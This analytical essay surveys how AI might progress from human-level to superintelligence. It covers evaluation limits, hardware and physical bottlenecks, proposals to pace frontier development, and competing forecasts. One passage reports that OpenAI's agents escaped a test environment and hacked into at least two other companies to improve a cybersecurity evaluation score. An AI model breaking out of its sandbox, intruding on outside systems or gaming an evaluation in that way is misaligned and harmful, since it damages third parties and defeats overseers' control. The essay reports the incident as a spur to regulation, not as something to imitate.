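Genewein and colleagues consider it a serious possibility that AI progress will slow because nobody can measure it well enough. Ding and Wang argue that an imperfect checker limits how far a system can improve by learning from its own results. However, people can often recognise success they could not have achieved themselves. A patient can recover without understanding the drug, and an engineer can measure whether a battery lasts longer without knowing how to design it. Science also advanced for centuries without a test of general intelligence.

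Genewein and colleagues suggest several kinds of test that do not depend on human answers. The simplest is a contest between AI systems, which is how people already compare superhuman chess programs. Contests have no maximum score, but they measure only relative strength at a particular game. Results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It is less clear how to design a similar test of cooperation.

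AI could also write the tests. This works well when a problem is easier to create than to solve. For example, a program can multiply two huge prime numbers and then test whether another system can recover them from the product, even if the program couldn't do so itself. Few problems in law or biology have this property. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

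Compression tests measure how well a system finds patterns by how briefly it can describe data. The first million digits of π take about 3.3 million bits to store digit by digit, but a short program can generate them all. A system that recognises the pattern can give such a program as its description, and anyone can check it by running the program. The SuperARC test generates problems of this general kind at different levels of complexity. Nobody can calculate the shortest possible description in general, so examiners can tell which of two systems did better but not how much improvement is still possible. Such a test is also weak evidence of how well a system can act in the world.

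The remaining option is to judge systems by their scientific discoveries or economic results. These are the hardest to dismiss as test-taking skill, but they come slowly and irregularly, and it can be difficult to tell how much the AI contributed.

No single test solves the evaluation problem, but together the tests make it unlikely that progress will stop completely. AI can keep improving in mathematics, programming and other subjects with good checks, and some of that ability will probably carry over to other subjects. The evaluation problem is a stronger reason to expect superhuman AI to remain uneven than to expect progress to stop. That unevenness matters because superintelligence requires superhuman performance on virtually all tasks.

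### Factories, organisms and experiments

Faster thinking does not make a crystal grow faster or a child grow up sooner. Genewein and colleagues call this the "embodied bottleneck". A self-improvement loop that needs physical tests can run no faster than the slowest test.

Chips are the most important case because better chips help every route. Norman Jouppi and colleagues reported in 2017 that Google's first AI chip, the TPU, took 15 months to go from design to use in data centres. That was unusually quick, and the chip was much simpler than today's.

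Suppose a modern chip takes 20 months: six to design, four to make the first samples, three to test and correct them, and seven to produce and install the chip in large numbers. Suppose also that each generation doubles computing power per dollar, and that work on each generation starts once the previous one is running. These illustrative figures give growth of about 1.5-fold a year, which matches the long-run trend.

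| What AI speeds up | Months per generation | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 1.5× | 64× |
| Design takes no time | 14 | 1.8× | 380× |
| Design takes no time and all other steps take half as long | 7 | 3.3× | 145,000× |

Perfectly automated design would help little on its own, because 14 of the 20 months would remain. To reach the last row, AI would also have to speed up the factories or design chips that improve fourfold with each generation instead of twofold.

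Companies can partly avoid the delay by working on several generations at once, so that a new chip comes out every year even if each takes nearly two. But the delay remains in a feedback loop where AI needs the computing power of one generation to design the next, because the design work can't start until the earlier chips are running.

The best reply is that much of AI development doesn't need new hardware. Slow hardware production does little to stop AI from repeatedly improving its own software, although that process may still run short of compute for experiments. Existing chips can also run more agents.

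Better planning can also reduce waiting in laboratory science. Suppose there are 4,096 possible explanations for a result, and each experiment takes three months and rules out half of those that remain. Running the experiments one after another takes 12 rounds, or three years. A researcher who could design all 12 in advance could run them at the same time and finish in three months. This works only if no experiment depends on the result of an earlier one, and in a new field some often do.

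Prediction can sometimes replace experiments. AlphaFold can predict in minutes a protein structure that might once have taken a laboratory months or years to determine. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over half a century. AI can save a lot of time where such records exist, but in other fields somebody has to collect the data first.

Physical delays therefore limit what a superintelligence could do quickly more than they limit whether one could exist. They also show a problem with the definition used here, which requires an ASI to work perhaps ten times as fast as large groups of experts. If a medical trial has to follow patients for five years, even an ASI could not finish it in six months. A reasonable version of the definition would compare speed only on the parts of a task that consist of thinking.

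### The limits of physics and computation

Physics also sets absolute limits, but present computers are far from most of them. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 chip, which draws about 700 watts, uses more than 100 million times that much energy for each low-precision operation. Even if every operation has to erase a thousand bits, energy efficiency could still improve roughly 100,000-fold.

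The speed of light matters sooner, because a signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth. A group of agents spread across the world therefore can't coordinate as closely as the parts of one chip, though it could still coordinate much faster than people do.

Some limits come from mathematics. For many problems, such as finding the shortest route through a large number of cities, the work required by every known exact method can grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. But a good approximation is usually enough. Researchers have found a route through 1.9 million places that is at most about 0.05% longer than the shortest possible.

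Unpredictability is harder to avoid. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, even a superintelligence would need measurements a thousand times as precise to extend the forecast by about 20 days.

None of these limits shows whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Genewein and colleagues explain that a useful impossibility result would have to rule out good approximations as well as perfect solutions, and theorists have few such results for the problems people care about. Often the only way to find out how good an approximation can be is to look for one.

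### Slowing down on purpose

People could also decide to slow AI development. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in one version. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as something to use if slowing down becomes necessary. OpenAI also supported the work in a company statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz).

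By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies now had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed the call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

The follow-up in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes another principle as a speed limit intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he also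 revealed a training delay at Anthropic in the essay, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different approach the same month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

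*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

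These measures would affect the four routes very differently.

| Measure | Scaling | New paradigms | Collectives | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | Strong effect | Blocks only designs that need large runs | Almost none | Partial |
| Cap based on perplexity | Limits pretraining | Applies if the design predicts text better | Almost none | Partial |
| Wait before a stronger model helps build the next | Small | Small | Almost none | Strong effect |
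| Approval before release | Delays sales | Delays sales | Limits public use | Little effect inside a company |
| Limit on how fast capabilities grow | Strong effect | Strong effect | Depends on whether tests cover groups | Strong effect |

A cap on training runs could make collectives larger, because a company that couldn't train a larger model would have a good reason to use its chips to run more agents. Suppose a data centre can complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. At the same number of operations per second, it could run a trained model with a trillion parameters and generate nearly 6 million tokens a second. That would support over 100,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each, or over 10,000 if the chips ran the model only a tenth as efficiently.

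Perplexity has a similar gap because it doesn't reflect most of the improvement from reinforcement learning, as the difference between GPT-4o and o3 showed. A company could therefore keep improving its models without crossing the limit.

The proposed waiting period would target self-improvement directly. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a company could make only about four to six large steps a year. But progress could still be very fast if each step were big, and companies might try to avoid the rule by making many small steps. Requiring approval before release would do less to limit self-improvement, since a company could use an unreleased model in its own research for months.

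Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time.

### The pressure to keep going

The main obstacle to any slowdown is competition, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and gain 2, even though both would prefer the 3 they would gain by slowing down together.

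Outside enforcement can change this. If a company that races alone loses 2 whenever an inspector catches it, slowing down is the better choice when the chance of being caught is above one half. This is a good argument for developing ways to check compliance before anyone needs them, as the employees' statement recommends.

The same reasoning applies to countries, where enforcement is much harder. Genewein and colleagues write that rivalry tends to favour states that adopt powerful technologies, whether or not those technologies improve people's lives. Strict rules in one country could also move development to another. The researchers consider coordinated international rules hard to achieve and perhaps unrealistic. Slowing down would also delay benefits such as medical treatments.

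Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to protect the established companies. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) supports regulation but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

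An accident could quickly change the politics. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own training and that Altman later said society might need time to adapt to new capabilities. A more harmful incident could lead governments to act despite the competition.

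A slowdown is easiest to enforce when it restricts hardware, because the largest data centres are few, expensive and impossible to hide. Restricting better algorithms is much harder, because a small team can develop or copy an algorithm. Limits on what AI systems are able to do could in principle cover both, but regulators would need a reliable way to measure ability. If they tested only single agents, a company could stay within the limit while running a group of agents that could do far more.

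## How the routes compare and how they combine

Cost, weak tests and regulation would slow some of the four routes much more than others. The table below compares how each route could lead from human-level AI to superintelligence.

| Route | Main input | How fast it could go | How well it can be forecast | What would stop it | First sign an outsider could see | Who could pursue it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
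| Scaling | Chips, power and money | About tenfold growth in effective compute a year, less once spending slows | Fairly well for compute, poorly for ability | Cost, probably before 2030 at recent growth rates | Construction of much larger data centres | A few very large companies and states |
| New paradigm | Ideas and experiments | A jump at an unknown date, then perhaps years of scaling up | Hardly at all | No better design exists, or nobody recognises it | A design whose lead grows as compute grows | Many could invent it, few could scale it up |
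| Collective | Compute for running agents | 4 to 25 times as many agents a year | Well for the number of agents, poorly for what they achieve | Work that can't be divided, and shared errors | A large team finishing an open-ended project that no single agent can | Anyone who can rent enough compute |
| Self-improvement | Automated researchers and experiments | Months if returns stay high, otherwise a temporary boost | Poorly, because it has no precedent | Harder ideas, too few experiments, slow human decisions | Several equal gains in ability, each faster than the last | Leading AI laboratories at first |

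Outsiders would probably notice scaling first, because the largest data centres take years to build and are impossible to hide. But a laboratory could use a new design or a much better automated researcher for months before releasing anything. A single burst of faster progress, such as the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, could be a one-off gain, so it is not a clear sign of self-improvement.

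Who could pursue self-improvement depends on what AI is improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish loops in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips using robots. A software explosion would need only existing chips and good algorithms, so they expect it to happen first in the United States, possibly inside a single company. An explosion that also needed better chips would involve suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needed many new factories too, countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would play a larger role.

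### Removing one route at a time

To see how much each route matters, we can remove it and ask what the others could still do. By the rough calculation for large groups, a company with 100,000 expert-level agents would need 8 to 37 times as many agents to outperform 30,000 human experts while working ten times as fast. The table shows how long that growth would take if scaling weakened or stopped.

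| What keeps improving | Growth in agents per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and algorithms | 10× | 11–19 months |
| Chips and algorithms, with flat spending | 4× | 18–31 months |
| Algorithms only, threefold a year | 3× | 23–39 months |
| Chips and algorithms, 1.5-fold a year each | 2.25× | 31–53 months |
| Algorithms only, 1.5-fold a year | 1.5× | 5–9 years |

A flat budget would add a year at most. Losing new chips and half the yearly progress in algorithms would add four to seven years, and these two losses could easily happen together, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Every row also depends on the agents already matching experts. If they only matched the median person, developers would first have to improve them, and without scaling that might require a new paradigm or a strong self-improvement loop.

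How much the lack of a new paradigm matters depends on how AGI arrives. If developers reach AGI with present methods, they will already have solved many of today's problems, such as learning on the job. Genewein and colleagues argue that even if individual systems then stalled near human level because they could not form new concepts, faster systems and larger groups could still go far beyond it. That seems plausible in mathematics and programming. In subjects where progress depends on deciding what to measure or explain, the lack of a new paradigm could cause a much longer delay, and no one has a good way to estimate how long.

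The figure of 8 to 37 is based on Ord's exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 for the returns to extra agents. If extra agents added little, with an exponent of only 0.3, the company would need about 65 million of them. It could still reach that number in just under three years if the number of agents grew tenfold each year, or in under five if it grew fourfold.

Work that can't be divided is a more serious obstacle. If 5% of a problem can't be divided, 30,000 people can already solve it almost 20 times as fast as one person, which is close to the limit for any number of people. A hundred million agents that think at human speed would hardly be faster. The agents would have to think roughly ten times as fast as people, or find a method that avoids the bottleneck, so this case depends on better chips and designs.

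In the remaining case, the self-improvement loop fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought still expect very rapid technological progress, even if training compute also stops growing. Their conservative scenario starts when AI contributes as much research effort as people do. From then on, the largest training runs stay the same size, algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year and compute for running models doubles each year, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. Forethought calculates that achieving a century's worth of progress, at the recent rate, in that decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. Even if this requirement is raised to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment, the growth in the scenario is a thousand times larger.

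That margin is less safe than it looks, because the allowance assumes that enough extra thinking can overcome physical bottlenecks. This assumption fails if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments. Forethought replies that a century of progress on average doesn't require a century of progress in every field, so mathematics and simulation could make up for slower work in medicine. This is reasonable for an average, but less reassuring for a superintelligence, which has to excel at virtually everything.

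If the software loop fades, one that includes hardware could also take over. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50% with the software loop alone, 75% with chip design added and 90% with chip production too. If adding a loop never prevents an acceleration, these figures imply an 80% chance that hardware would eventually cause one where software alone could not. The estimates are very rough and leave out regulation and war. An acceleration that depended on hardware would also start much more slowly. Training a new model takes about three months, so ten rounds of improvement could take two and a half years. If each round needed a new factory that took three years to build, ten rounds would take thirty years.

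These cases remove one route and leave the others intact, but in practice a single failure could weaken several. If each of the four routes had an independent 50% chance of leading to superintelligence, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 94%. But suppose every route needs AI that can judge its own results in subjects without a reliable test, and the chance of getting such AI is 60%. Then the chance of at least one route succeeding can't exceed 60%, however many routes there are.

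### How the routes feed one another

The most important chain linking the routes starts with compute. More chips can run more automated researchers, which can look for new AI designs, and a better design gets more capability from the same chips.

For example, suppose a laboratory has enough compute to test 50 new designs a year at a useful scale, and one design in 200 is a real advance. It would find one every four years on average. If AI researchers could recognise three-quarters of the bad designs in advance, the wait would fall to about a year. If the new design were ten times as efficient, the laboratory could then test 500 designs a year at the same level of performance, or run ten times as many AI researchers.

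Daniel Kokotajlo of the non-profit AI Futures Project expects this sequence. In the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he names continual learning and learning from less data as the most plausible limits of the present paradigm. He doubts that either is necessary for AI to speed up AI research dramatically, and he expects paradigm shifts soon after that speed-up. On this view, a missing ability delays superintelligence only if AI can't help develop it.

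The routes can also hinder each other, because they compete for the same chips. Suppose AI does all of a laboratory's research, with 20% of the research compute running the AI researchers and 80% running experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, the best division would be 55% for AI researchers and 45% for experiments, which would make research about 35% faster. Moving more chips to the researchers after that would slow research down, since they would have too few experiments to learn from. To go faster still, the laboratory would need more chips or better researchers.

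A new paradigm could also make existing chips less useful. Transformers spread quickly partly because they suited the chips of the time. A design that worked best on analogue hardware might be far more efficient, but companies would have to build that hardware before they could benefit much.

### Published pictures of the transition

Accounts of how the transition might go rely on different routes. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, follows a fictional company whose agents take over its AI research. The same group later built a mathematical model, the AI Futures Model. By contrast, *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, treats AI like earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to transform the economy.

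| Picture | Main route | What it times | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Self-improvement by a large group of agents | Superhuman coding to ASI | Less than a year |
| AI Futures Model | Self-improvement and growing compute | Automated coding to ASI | One forecaster gives 30% for under a year and 60% for under three |
| Three types of explosion | Self-improvement through software, chip design and factories | Acceleration after AI takes over the work | Months for software, years for factories |
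| Forethought's century in a decade | A growing population of AI researchers | A century of progress once AI matches human research effort | Ten years or less |
| DeepMind report | All four | AGI to ASI | No single figure |
| AI as normal technology | Adoption by people and companies | Invention to widespread effects | Decades |

In the AI Futures Model, AI first automates coding, then learns "research taste" (choosing good directions and learning from experiments), and finally improves itself without human researchers. In the median case, better taste alone can't keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, still gives a 60% chance of reaching ASI within three years of automated coding, partly because AI would also speed up hardware and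 the wider economy.

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible. In the gradual scenario, software alone is not enough, so progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as chip design and factories improve. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and acceleration resumes later with better hardware. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before progress can slow. They estimate that software has room for twelve tenfold improvements, chip technology for another six, and chip production for another five using energy captured on Earth. Physical limits are therefore unlikely to stop even the rapid scenario early.

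DeepMind's report gives no timetable. It suggests that society may go through a series of large changes as AI advances in different sciences and technologies, rather than a single change when AGI arrives. This view fits the uneven abilities of present systems better than a sharp transition does. But it is hard to refute, because the report also allows for progress that speeds up, levels off near human level or proves as ordinary as the internet.

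### How the forecasts have fared

AI Futures Project checked the dated predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* and, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion a year. The leading US company had a smaller lead than predicted, perhaps two months at most instead of three to nine.

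In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated that, as of August 2026, progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which predictions they counted and how they averaged them. One clear miss was China, which had not merged its AI projects or made acquiring compute a national priority to the extent predicted for mid-2026.

AI research at Anthropic seems to have sped up about as much as the scenario predicted for the end of 2026, but with agents that can do much less on their own. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by then, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that at least one company has reached roughly that level. A model keeping pace with the scenario would also complete coding tasks of about three working weeks 80% of the time. METR's best result is far shorter, at about 27 hours with a 50% success rate,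 although the tasks are not the same.

The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model did, mostly because the earlier model overestimated how much partly automated research would speed up progress. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down, but Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group now proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

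A simple calculation in the August update shows where such dates come from. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months. He expected full coding automation at a speed-up of about 20, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If coding were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, the date would be September 2027. With Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound of 1.04 times, it would be spring 2030. This wide range of starting estimates therefore moves the date by only about two and a half years, but the calculation depends on the doubling time staying the same.

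Other forecasts are harder to grade. A two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* leaves his forecast of AGI by 2027 open and finds AI revenue well below what he predicted. Forethought's main claim can't be tested yet because AI does not match human research effort. But in March 2025 Forethought expected AI to be able to do many month-long tasks in three to six years, because the time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete, was doubling every seven months. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest rate, it would reach a working month around September 2027, before the start of Forethought's range.

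Narayanan and Kapoor make few dated predictions. Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of methods, the creation of products, their early use, and the slower adaptation of people and organisations. The mathematical results of 2026 belong to the first stage, so they don't refute the pair's view. Many people took disappointment with GPT-5 as support for that view, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* objected that a single product release should not change what anyone thinks about AI's long-term course.

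That is a sensible standard, but their argument is weakest for AI research. Laboratories are the first users of their own models, and they can change how they work much faster than hospitals or schools, as they have already done with coding. AI could become superhuman in a few laboratories while most of the economy still used it like ordinary software.

### What experts expect

Few surveys ask directly about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers and others how soon superintelligence would follow machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. That is close to a constant chance of about 5% a year, which reaches 50% after roughly 14 years. This is much slower than most of the scenarios above. The respondents answered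 before large language models existed, so the survey is mainly useful as a record of what experts once thought.

Later surveys show that such answers are sensitive to wording. According to the AI Futures Project, a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The medians for these two similar questions are 69 years apart, which is longer than most estimates of the whole transition.

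*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026. Experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) both expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. This suggests that the past year's events surprised them, but AI's impact on society differs from the speed of a transition to superintelligence.

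### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The AI Futures Project defines an ASI as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Such a system might still not meet DeepMind's definition, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly estimate when AI will affect society, so they could be right about that even if a laboratory built a superintelligence within a few years.

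Among people who use similar definitions, the most important assumption is probably how quickly AI's research taste improves. If it improves quickly, AI needs fewer experiments and a shortage of compute matters less. In the August update, Kokotajlo sets the parameter for this rate at 3, while Lifland sets it at 2.3. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after automated coding, and Lifland expected it after about two.

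The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. In Anthropic's test from the spring, models rarely improved on researchers' good decisions. In more recent preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on verifiable research judgements. Neither test shows whether AI can choose a research programme that produces valuable results years later.

Forecasters also disagree about how well abilities gained in one field carry over to others. A self-improvement loop that starts with software can lead to full superintelligence only if its gains extend to fields where work can't be checked automatically, such as medicine and management.

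The fast scenarios assume that better AI will shorten physical delays as well as research. Davidson and colleagues' rapid scenario requires AI to greatly reduce the time needed to make chips and build factories. Someone who expects these times to stay about the same could accept the rest of the scenario and still expect the hardware part of the transition to take decades.
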